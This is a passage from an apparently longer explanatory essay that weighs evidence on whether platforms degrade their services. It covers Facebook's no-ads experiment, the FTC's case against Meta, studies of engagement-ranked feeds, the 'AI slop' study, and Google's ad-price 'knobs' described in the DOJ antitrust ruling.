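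Myspace is the standard example of a social network that collapsed. News Corp bought its parent company in 2005 for $580 million and sold Myspace six years later for about $35 million. In between, Google agreed to pay at least $900 million to supply search and ads there if Myspace met its traffic targets, which gave the company a strong reason to chase page views. This seems to fit Doctorow's summary, in which a platform squeezes its users and then dies. But Myspace's users also had a better alternative in Facebook, whose bot was fetching their old messages for them. Belleflamme argues that dominant platforms rarely collapse from greed alone, and Myspace doesn't contradict him, because it was also losing to a rival.

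## Do more ads leave users worse off?

Unlike Myspace's users, who left when something better came along, Facebook's have mostly stayed, so counting departures can't show how much its ads bother them. Facebook keeps ads out of a random 0.5% of newsfeeds, and in 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to estimate how much worse off the ads leave everyone else.

### What people wanted for a month away

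People in the no-ads group have never seen an ad in their newsfeed, though they may see a few elsewhere on the site. Between 25 March and 7 April 2022, Facebook invited people from both groups to take a survey in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Germany. Each person who agreed got one offer of money to stop using Facebook for a month, which they could only accept or refuse. A computer picked the amount at random from nine options ranging from $5 to $100.

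Meta told them that it would pay a random sample of those who accepted, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Someone willing to give up Facebook for $30 should accept $40, since they might be paid, and has nothing to gain by accepting $20.

From 53,083 responses, the team estimated the median price for leaving Facebook, meaning the offer that half of people would refuse. It was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. If ads make Facebook less valuable, people who see them should be willing to leave for less. They were, but only by about 90 cents, which could easily be chance. The data are consistent with ads lowering the median price by as much as $3.06 or raising it by as much as $1.25. The team calculated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of more than $3.18, about a tenth of the price.

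This kind of survey can detect a loss that a count of visits would miss. In the four-slot example, the user with a switching cost of 13 kept coming back while the page fell in value from 34 to 16, but the payment she would have accepted to leave fell by 18.

People who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but it's unclear whether this reflects a harm that didn't show up in the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention two possible explanations and couldn't tell which was right. People may leave Facebook to buy something they saw advertised, and be glad they did, or ads may take the place of posts that would have held their attention for longer.

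Facebook was then earning an average of $3.18 per user per month worldwide (the match with the detection threshold is a coincidence) and about $16 in the United States and Canada. If American users resemble the whole sample, the ads earned Facebook several times the typical user's loss from seeing them. An economist adding up everyone's gains and losses would call that a good trade, even though it could mean a small loss for users and a large gain for Meta.

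### Who answered, and who asked

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth did during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Meta also ran the survey and checked whether people stayed away. These ties and Meta's role don't make the result wrong, and the team listed the survey in a public registry of experiments, but no outsider could repeat the work without Meta's help.

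Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues also report, in *Online Appendix for “The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads”*, that 4.7% of people without ads answered the question after seeing the invitation, compared with 3.7% of people with ads. They suspect that people without ads click on more things. But if the people whom ads annoy most are also the least likely to fill in a survey from Facebook, the ads group would look more content than it is. The team got similar results with and without adjusting for age, number of friends, recent activity and several other traits, but it could not adjust for annoyance itself.

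The sample did not include people who had already quit Facebook. If ads had driven many people away, the ads group should contain fewer long-standing members than the other group. But half of each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and the median lengths of membership differed by 11 days.

The $31 figure is rough. Meta emailed real offers to 381 people, of whom 170 accepted and 113 completed the month. Some may have missed the email, and others may have wanted more money than they had said. These problems matter less for the comparison, as long as they affected both groups equally.

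Even a loss too small for this survey to detect could be large in total. If ads left each of Facebook's 240 million American users worse off by the equivalent of a dollar a month, the combined loss would be about $2.9 billion a year.

The experiment also compares the 2022 ad load only with no ads, so it can't show whether the latest increase hurt users more than the first few ads did. And it tests only the effect of ads. The same kind of software chooses the other posts for both groups, so if Facebook had made that software much worse for everyone, both prices could have fallen by the same amount, leaving the gap at about 90 cents.

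### The evidence in FTC v. Meta

The no-ads group also came up in the FTC's 2020 lawsuit against Meta, which alleged an illegal monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC argued, among other things, that Meta had raised the quality-adjusted price of Facebook and Instagram by making them worse. Judge James Boasberg rejected the whole case in November 2025, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is an unusually detailed public record of how a platform decides how many ads to show.

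Meta's witnesses testified that ads were harmless to users, but Judge Boasberg didn't believe them. Facebook users who saw no ads spent 7% more time there. Zuckerberg had called ad load a "tax" in an update to Meta's board, and the top two complaints in one Instagram survey were both about too many ads.

But Boasberg thought users' dislike of ads was slight. Meta had estimated that cutting teenagers' ads by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often, and that halving ads for young adults, who are also especially sensitive to them, would add just 1% to their sessions. European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions. These cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than one user in 10,000 had bought one.

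Low subscription sales suggest that few people lose €8 a month to ads, but they don't show whether people lose a smaller amount. The no-ads experiment does not rule out a loss of about $3 a month for the typical user, and someone losing $3 would have good reason not to pay €7.99 to avoid it. Sales would therefore be low whether the typical user lost $3 or nothing.

The FTC (2025) told the court that ad load in Facebook's main feed had more than tripled between late 2014 and January 2025, and that this had not greatly reduced people's use of the app. It also said that Zuckerberg had raised Instagram's ad load in 2015 and 2018 largely to relieve problems at Facebook. Meta argued that its ads had become better. The agency answered that a company facing real competition would have had to give users the better ads without adding more of them.

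Meta also pointed to the features it had added over the years. The FTC replied in its *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025) that Meta hadn't shown any connection between the new features and the extra ads, so the features shouldn't excuse the ads. Meta's expert economist had conceded that consumers wouldn't want more ads if everything else stayed the same.

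Boasberg gave several reasons for finding that quality had not fallen. He thought it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago, before Reels, the short videos that Meta added to both apps in answer to TikTok. He also held that the burden of ads depends on their quality as well as their number. The share of people who bought something after seeing an ad had risen steadily, and according to an internal document, Meta would raise ad load only when ad quality was improving.

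The FTC had also relied on surveys in which users rated Meta lower and lower. Boasberg accepted the company's explanation that the ratings mostly reflect news coverage. They had gone up when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely between countries that had identical apps. The agency replied that Meta's own research chief had admitted under questioning that people's experience of the product also affects the ratings. Boasberg agreed, but thought the effect of news coverage overwhelmed it.

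In response to the complaint that Meta had neglected posts from friends, he found that people post less than they used to. When Facebook showed some users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, the time they spent hardly changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a random group, everyone else spent almost 50% more time in the app than that group did. These experiments measured time, so their results are open to the same doubt as the 9.4%.

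Boasberg also reasoned that if Meta could have made money years ago by showing as many ads as it does now, it would have done so, and that ads must therefore have become less of a burden since. This assumes that Meta was already showing as many ads as people would put up with. But later in the same opinion, he describes Meta launching features with few ads, waiting for people to get used to them and then adding more. Ad load in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022, after the app had caught on. In Boasberg's words, "Meta squeezed it for all it was worth." Meta did the same with Stories, the posts that vanish after a day, and had begun to raise the ad load on Reels.

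A company that deliberately starts with fewer ads than users will tolerate can add more later without improving them, which is close to Krugman's account of how a business with network effects behaves. A rising ad load is therefore poor evidence that the ads have improved. The purchase figures support Boasberg's view more strongly.

Comparing today's apps with those of ten years ago also doesn't quite answer the FTC's complaint, because an app can improve a great deal and still be worse than it would have been with fewer ads. Boasberg left that possibility open but said that direct proof of it was "elusive". For ads, the no-ads group comes close to a direct test. Those users had the new features without the newsfeed ads, and in 2022 they wanted about the same amount of money to leave as everyone else. This is better support for his view that the loss is small than his comparison with the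 old apps.

### The people who get the most ads

The trial also produced evidence for something that Doctorow had suspected without proof. Meta sets ad load separately for each user. It tracks how often each person clicks on ads and how much the ads make them cut back, and it shows more ads to those it expects to cut back less. This is the separate deal for each of Ana, Ben and Cara, which left Cara worst off. (Doctorow had friends' posts in mind, and the evidence here is only about ads.)

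Boasberg called the FTC's account of how ad load varies between users "mostly true" but didn't think it proved a monopoly, since cinemas and airlines also charge some customers more than others. According to *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), a small minority of users get a reduced ad load and most get a raised one, though those shares depend on what load counts as normal.

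If Meta takes the most value from its most attached users, the gap between the ads and no-ads groups should be widest among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested something like this by splitting users into thirds by how long they had been on Facebook, and again by how much time they spent there. The longest-standing and heaviest users wanted the most money to leave, but none of the thirds showed a significant gap between people with ads and people without. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise, so this counts against a large hidden loss among loyal users but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

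MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC asked an appeals court in October 2026 to reinstate its case against Meta. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has urged the court not to, partly because the Chamber disputes how the agency describes consumers' behaviour.

### Radio, search and shopping

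Ads may bother Facebook users less than radio listeners, who can't scroll past them and have to wait. In a long experiment at Pandora, Goli and colleagues found that listening hours fell almost linearly as the number of audio ads rose, and that more people eventually stopped using the service.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, who ran the app-store test with one to six ads per search, describe Pandora's experiment and two others. In one, Moshary (2025) compared an online shop's usual ads with no ads. People bought more without ads and the shop earned more commission, but not enough to replace the lost advertising income. In the other, Sahni and Zhang (2024) studied a search engine that cut the average number of ads above its organic results from 1 to 0.83. The company's ad revenue fell, and users' clicks didn't change significantly.

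The app store results show why use is a poor guide to satisfaction. With six ads instead of one, the share of people who searched on a given day dropped from 4.95% to 4.84%, but searches per person rose by about 3%. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think people had to search again because the first page no longer showed what they wanted. They note that people also searched more in Bing experiments when the results were worse. Sahni and Zhang, by contrast, treated heavier use of the search engine they studied as a sign that people were benefiting. Both interpretations can be right in their own setting, but people in the app store also installed fewer apps, so the extra searching there was probably a nuisance.

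Ads did measurable harm where they interrupted people or pushed down something they were looking for. The store, the shop and the search engine still earned more with the ads than without them, so they had no financial reason to stop, at least during the tests. None of those three studies estimated users' losses in money. Facebook's experiment did, which makes it the most useful of these studies if that estimate measures what it seems to.

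### A service people would rather nobody had

How much money a person would want for leaving Facebook depends on whether her friends are still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, and how much it would be worth to them to have fellow students leave as well. Many who wanted money to leave on their own would have paid for everyone to leave together.

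Suppose that a student's life is worth 5 to her if nobody at her college uses an app. If everyone uses it, including her, her life is worth 2, because the app takes up her evenings. If everyone uses it except her, it's worth −4, because she misses the parties. She would want 6 to leave alone, so a survey that measures only that amount would count the app as a benefit worth 6. But she would also pay up to 3 for the app to disappear. She can give both answers without being confused or addicted, because most of the 6 reflects the harm of being left out, which exists only because of the app.

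So the $31 doesn't show whether Facebook makes its users better off. Some of it reflects pleasure, and some may reflect not wanting to be the only one absent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to have become more careful on this point. Their working paper reported no significant difference between the groups in "welfare gains from Facebook", while their December 2025 abstract reported none in "users' valuation of Facebook".

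The comparison between the two groups is more reliable. If ads reduce the student's enjoyment by 1, she will want 5 instead of 6 to leave, and the difference still measures her loss from the ads. The trap raises both amounts by a similar amount, so its effect mostly cancels out.

The experiment can't detect the effect of other people's ads, because both groups suffer it equally. Nearly all the friends of a person in the no-ads group see ads, and they spend less time on Facebook because of them. If those friends would otherwise have posted or replied more, their ads make Facebook duller for her too. The effect may be small by now, since Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. It was probably larger when friends' posts filled the feed.

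Removing ads for everyone would also cause harm that removing them for one person does not. Facebook would lose most of its income and might charge users or spend less on the service. Small firms would lose a cheap way to reach customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that when online ads became less effective in the United States, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. They expect at least some of these wider effects of ads to be positive.

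### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would change the ads for whole communities. Facebook has more than 3 billion users, so its existing no-ads group must contain about 15 million people, scattered at random around the world. Meta could instead choose a similar number in whole towns or universities, and would lose roughly the same revenue if it picked places where ads earn about the average. Some communities would have no ads, some would have the 2014 ad load, and the rest would keep the current one. All of them would have the same features, so the test would answer the FTC's question about today's app with an earlier ad load.

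The test would have to run for at least a year, because the effects at Pandora more than doubled between two months and twelve. At the end, an independent team would ask people, with real money at stake, how much they would have to be paid to leave the platform by themselves, and how much to leave if everyone else in town left too. The team would also have to track down the people who had quit.

If people in the towns with fewer ads wanted clearly more money to leave the platform, but were no keener on leaving together, ads would be harming users more than the 2022 survey suggests. If people wanted the same amount in every town, Meta's defenders would be right about ads. If people in every town would pay for everyone to leave together, ads would be a minor part of the problem.

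Half of the communities at each level should also get a different way of ranking posts, because how much ads harm users may depend on the posts around them. An ad that interrupts a cousin's wedding photos is worse for a user than one between two videos she didn't want to see.

An experiment that changed the number of ads for whole towns would give a less precise answer than one that changed it for scattered individuals, because neighbours resemble each other and people have friends elsewhere. Even a perfect version couldn't show how Facebook would behave with only a third of its advertising, because ads shown to users in other towns would still fund it.

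## Do engagement-ranked feeds give users what they want?

A feed can get worse without showing more ads, and Meta's no-ads experiment couldn't detect that kind of decline. The ranking software learns mostly from engagement, so when a change increases clicks and time spent, the people who run the feed can sincerely conclude that users like it better.

Some researchers who test feeds measure time spent, which a company can count for itself. Others measure stated satisfaction, meaning whether people say they wanted the posts they saw, and others measure wellbeing or political attitudes. These outcomes often change independently, so a finding that a feed doesn't make people more partisan, for example, is no evidence that they enjoy it.

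### How a well-meaning company can get it wrong

A platform can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

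In their model, a user has a considered side and an impulsive side. The considered side wants to see a certain number of posts and then leave. But each post has some chance of triggering the impulsive side, and when it does, the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. The considered side can end the visit only after a post that doesn't trigger the impulsive side.

Let *n* be the average number of posts the user wants, *v* what each of those is worth to her, *W* what she would get from spending the same time elsewhere, and *p* the chance that a post triggers the impulse. Once she has had enough, the impulse carries her through *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … extra posts on average, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). She gets nothing from these and still gives up *W* for each. So, on average,

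posts seen = *n* + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net gain = *n*(*v* − *W*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 1.4 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Chance of the impulse | Posts she sees | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Better posts | 13 | 0 | 13 | 5.2 |
| More compulsive posts | 10 | 3 in 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 10 | 4 in 5 | 14 | 0 |
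| Most compulsive | 10 | 9 in 10 | none, because she stays away | 0 |

Better posts and more compulsive posts both lengthen her visit from 10 posts to 13. Better posts raise her gain and more compulsive posts cut it by three quarters, but the company sees the same visit length in both cases. If it keeps choosing whatever makes visits longest, it will settle on the feed with 14 posts, which is worth nothing to her. If it goes a step further, she would lose by visiting, so she quits. The company then sees a user whose visits had been getting steadily longer suddenly disappear.

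Compulsive posts can be good for her if they are also more enjoyable. Suppose the posts that trigger the impulse raise *v* by 0.4 × *p*. Her gain then rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from zero to one half, where she sees 11 posts. After that, her visits keep getting longer but her gain falls, reaching zero when she sees about 17.5 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what she wants only up to 11 posts.

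This model involves no greed or lock-in, so a feed that people regret using isn't proof of enshittification in the narrow sense. But advertising makes the mistake profitable. If the ad load stays the same, the company earns 30% more from either 13-post feed than from the original, so it has little reason to find out which one it has built.

The model treats a user's considered side as the real person. That seems right for someone who regrets losing an evening to TikTok, but it is still a judgement. The model also assumes that the user knows how her visits turn out on average and stays away if they leave her worse off. Someone who misjudges this could end up worse off than if she had stayed away. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. We would expect this if many users were near the bottom of the table.

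Clicks are also poor evidence of what people want because they partly reflect earlier recommendations. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item grows a little with each click and shrinks each time she ignores it. Of the five ranking methods they tested, all except random selection soon narrowed her feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The methods with the most information about her narrowed it fastest, while a steady supply of new items slowed the process. The team assumed that interests drift in this way, so the simulation shows the effects of such drift but doesn't measure how strong it is in real people.

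### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking people about individual posts is one way to separate impulse from considered preference. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, while hiding the page from them. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

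Users rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the tweets from the chronological feed. This is a very small difference, since one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. They rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations *lower* than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm increased time spent while hardly improving satisfaction overall and lowering it for political tweets.

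The algorithm's tweets also left people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected people to feel happier and less angry, because they thought a company that tests whether users come back would end up favouring pleasant posts.

The team then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But nearly all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. When the team chose between equally rated tweets by favouring those without hostility, hostility fell a good deal and the feed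 didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side. A platform might do better because it has millions of posts to choose from instead of twenty.

The algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, so the chronological feed only partly reflected their own choices. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

The best-known test of a feed algorithm took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave random groups of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and published the results in *Science* in 2023. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that the Facebook group used Instagram more and the Instagram group used TikTok more.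 According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, the chronological feed contained almost half as much hateful and intolerant content but more from untrustworthy sources, which Meta's algorithm normally ranks lower. The researchers found no measurable change in how polarised users were, what they knew about the election or how much they trusted institutions.

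Users spent less time on the chronological feed, but their attitudes didn't change. They may have liked the feed less or just had enough of it sooner. Their move to Instagram and TikTok suggests that they were bored, since they still wanted something to scroll through.

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the findings added to evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud, who led the academics with Tucker, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "not the statement we would make". Tucker cautioned that the test was short, changed one platform at a time and took place when people were hearing about the election everywhere. Meta had also switched on emergency measures to show users better news.

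A later experiment on X gives another reason for caution. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The team randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

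Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, but didn't measurably change their wellbeing. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these.

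Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists and some users began to follow them, so the activists' posts would still appear after a switch to the chronological feed. If so, switching the algorithm off doesn't give users the feed they would have had without it. Guess's team could only switch an algorithm off, for people who had mostly used algorithmic feeds for years. However, the X users on the chronological feed had gone out of their way to choose it, and may differ from the others in ways Gauthier's team couldn't measure.

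### Changing what the ranking rewards

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, so other researchers have built new rankings and used browser extensions to apply them to people's real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down in some users' feeds and adding them to others'.

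People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In small surveys inside the feed, those who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger out of 100. At the end, the groups didn't differ in the emotions they reported for the past week, so the effect on mood seems to have passed quickly. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

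The change didn't significantly affect time spent, visits or reposts. But people who saw fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their comparison group. That gap could be chance in a group of 727 people, but a company would want a much larger test before concluding that a calmer feed doesn't reduce engagement.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from reliable outlets. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts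 that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value.

Pooling the five alternatives, the team found that:

- people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds *more* on X;
- they reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations;
- their dislike of the other party, relative to their own, fell by 0.027 standard deviations;
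- their wellbeing and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change.

The increase on X is surprising because, if companies have already tuned their feeds to hold attention, any outside change should reduce it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking may not be the best available even for its own business.

Most of the fall in satisfaction came from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The added news lowered satisfaction slightly. It also reduced partisan hostility more than any other alternative, though that effect was small too. The ranking that favoured considerate posts and pushed down insults reduced hostility almost as much, without a significant fall in satisfaction.

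These effects are tiny, perhaps partly because the extension didn't work on phones. The team also tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The fall in hostility only just passed that threshold, though it is similar in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The fall in satisfaction passed a stricter threshold.

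### Search results

Search engines ought to be easier to judge than feeds, because someone who types in a question usually wants to get an answer and leave. But engagement is an even poorer guide to what users want from search than from feeds. On Bing and in the Asian app store, people searched *more* when the results got worse.

In a 2024 paper, *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Janek Bevendorff and colleagues in Germany assessed the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. Most of the reviews in the results contained affiliate links, which pay the writer a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. All three search engines also let through large spam campaigns. Google replied that the study covered only product reviews, and that its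 results had improved during the year.

These pages serve shoppers worse, but the search engine doesn't collect the commission, so review spam looks more like outsiders gaming a ranking than a company moving value to itself. It would be closer to enshittification if the company tolerated the spam because poor organic results sent people to the ads, but counting affiliate links can't test that. The searches also predate the AI-written answers that Google now puts above many results, so they don't show how well Google serves shoppers in 2026.

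### What people call AI slop

AI tools have made eye-catching posts very cheap to produce. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated video, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring and loses his partner to a rich white cat. To learn what people think of such content, Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", from six forums between January 2023 and early October 2025.

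People complained about merged bodies, misspelled signs and plots that made no sense. Many were disturbed by the cruelty, and one asked, "Why are so many AI slop videos about animal abuse?" Others blamed the platforms' algorithms or described trying to avoid the videos. Some found the videos entertaining. Li and Banks conclude that users disagree about what counts as slop, and they include that disagreement in their definition.

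The study records perceptions. Li and Banks searched for the insult "slop", so they mostly found people who were already annoyed. Someone who enjoys the cat's misfortunes has no reason to use the word. The comments therefore can't show how much of a feed is AI-made or how many viewers dislike it.

The 186.5 million views don't show that people like it, either. Someone who stops to work out why a cat has human fingers and someone who is moved by the story are both counted as viewers. Li and Banks report that Facebook vice president Jagjit Chawla said the company treats AI-made posts like any others and goes by how users respond. They object that this leaves users to filter the posts themselves, often with a "Not interested" button that research suggests may seem ineffective.

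Slop could still be part of enshittification in the narrow sense. TikTok, for example, pays creators largely according to how widely their videos spread, so people who make slop can gain from a feed that shows it. This study did not measure whether viewers are worse off as a result.

### The case for recommended feeds

Defenders of recommended feeds say that users choose them over posts from friends. When Guess's team removed the algorithm, people went to another app that had one. In the experiments that Judge Boasberg cited, Reels kept people on the platform longer, but extra posts from friends did not. On X, 76% of the participants in the 2023 experiment were already using the algorithmic feed. Users may find strangers' videos more entertaining than posts from people they know.

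Most of this evidence concerns time spent, which doesn't distinguish the feed of better posts from the feed of more compulsive ones. The 76% should also count for less, because the algorithmic feed was X's default and people had to switch to get the other one. The ratings that Milli and colleagues collected are better evidence, since participants judged each tweet after reading it. They preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but only slightly, and the alternative was just the latest tweets from accounts they followed. A stronger test would compare the algorithm with a feed that learns from what people say they want, and the tweets that participants picked out for themselves did leave them happier and less angry than the algorithm's did.

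What people watch in their feeds also affects what they can choose from later. Posts from friends now account for only a small part of the time people spend on Meta's apps, and someone whose holiday photos reach few friends has less reason to post more. A user who prefers the videos on Facebook in 2026 may have fewer friends' posts to choose from partly because of those videos.

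## Are advertisers, sellers and publishers squeezed too?

A feed that keeps people on it longer gives the company more attention to sell. In the third stage of Doctorow's account, the company makes its terms worse for advertisers, sellers and publishers until they keep little of the benefit. Higher bills alone don't prove this, because a business may be paying more for something better. The test is whether it paid more for the same thing or got less for the same money. Lawsuits have forced companies to hand over internal documents about their prices, so we now know whether some of these customers were squeezed.

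### What a click costs on Google

Google scores search ads much as Facebook does, by multiplying the bid by the predicted click rate. If advertiser A bids $5 a click and has a predicted click rate of 10%, it scores 5 × 0.10 = 0.50. If advertiser B bids $6 with a predicted rate of 5%, it scores 0.30, so A gets the better position.

A then pays just enough to beat B. At a 10% click rate, A needs $3.00 a click to match B's 0.30, so it pays about $3.00 and not the $5 it offered. Economists call this a second-price auction, because the runner-up's bid determines the winner's price. It lets A bid what a click is really worth to it and rely on competition to bring the price down. (Google's actual formula also subtracts a term for ad blindness. If that term is the same for both ads, it doesn't change the price.)

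Google can change this price even if no advertiser changes its bid. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he described three "pricing knobs" that Google had used on its text ads.

One of them, "squashing", raises the runner-up's predicted click rate. If Google raises B's rate from 5% to 6%, B scores 0.36 and A pays $3.60 per click, 20% more than before. A's ad stays in the same place and gets the same clicks. If a click is worth $5 to A, its gain from each one drops from $2.00 to $1.40, and Google collects the other 60 cents.

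A Google executive testified that squashing was mainly meant to help smaller advertisers, who could rarely beat a few large ones. It could do that, since raising B's rate to 9% would have given B a score of 0.54 and the top position. But after the launch, about 95% of searches showed the same ads as before, and Google's staff judged squashing by whether it raised revenue.

Google could also adjust ad prices through format pricing, which applied to the extra links and lines of text that make an ad larger. Google gave these away at first and began to charge more for them in 2017. Staff admitted that they had "no way to say what formats should cost". Format pricing accounted for about 20% of text ad revenue per thousand searches by the time Google replaced it.

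Google launched the replacement in 2019 and did not let advertisers opt out. The new system occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads at random. B would then sometimes win with the weaker score, and A could guarantee its place only by bidding much more. Mehta calculated that in early 2020 a top bidder needed to bid 370% more than the runner-up to do so.

### Rises that advertisers blamed on themselves

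Google often used these knobs to raise prices by between 5% and 15% at a time, and it tested the increases first. In a 2017 experiment, it sharply raised format prices for 15% of advertisers for six weeks, and half of the extra revenue remained after they had adjusted their spending. Tests of squashing and of the random swaps gave similar results, so Google could expect a change that raised revenue by 10% at first to keep it about 5% higher permanently.

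Google had decided to show people fewer ads because of its long tests of ad blindness, but it concluded from its long tests of prices that most advertisers would keep buying ads when prices rose.

The advertisers would have had trouble reacting, because ad prices already vary a lot. Half of advertisers saw changes of 10% or more from one week to the next, so Google's staff considered a 10% rise safe. They planned to spread one very large increase over 18 months. In a Google study of how advertisers explained changes in the price of a click, they attributed the changes to their own decisions, their competitors or the time of year in 85% of the explanations.

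Managers also used the knobs to hit targets. If revenue looked likely to fall short, they could call a "code yellow", which made finding more revenue the top priority. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* reproduces a 2018 Google slide, according to which rising revenue per thousand searches was making up for slower growth in the number of searches, as Krugman's account would predict.

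Advertisers lost some control as well. When Google began entering ads in auctions for misspelled versions of their keywords, advertisers who accounted for about a quarter of its ad revenue opted out. Google removed the option in 2014. In 2020 it stopped telling advertisers about many of the rarer searches on which people had clicked their ads. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, the share of keywords that staff couldn't see rose from about 5% to 20%. Mehta thought these changes were arguably small, but typical of a company that had no need to worry about losing customers.

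### Google's defence

Google argued that its ads cost more because they had improved, and that their quality-adjusted price had fallen. Its expert witness testified that the share of people who clicked on an ad had risen from 10% in 2011 to more than 30% in 2021. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, said his team was coming up with "better prices or more fair prices" that were higher than the old ones.

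Mehta accepted that more clicks might mean better results for advertisers, but he found the evidence for a stable or falling quality-adjusted price weak. More people were shopping online and searching on their phones over the same years, which would also have raised the click rate. The click rate also doesn't measure how much business each click brings in for the price, and an advertiser who pays by the click gains only if that increases.

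He also thought that advertisers could be squeezed even if ads improved. Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser and the auction sets its price at $5. He believed Google aimed to push the price towards $9. A strong rival could offer the same click for $7. Without one, Google keeps most of the value of any improvement, including value that would otherwise have gone to advertisers.

This is the strongest evidence for the third stage of enshittification, because it comes from a full trial and from Google's own records. Advertisers paid more for the same ad in the same place, but that doesn't show they were worse off in 2020 than in 2010. The price of a click more than doubled in the years after 2013, according to the Justice Department, but advertisers kept buying, so most presumably still made money on the clicks.

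### The bidder that Amazon invented

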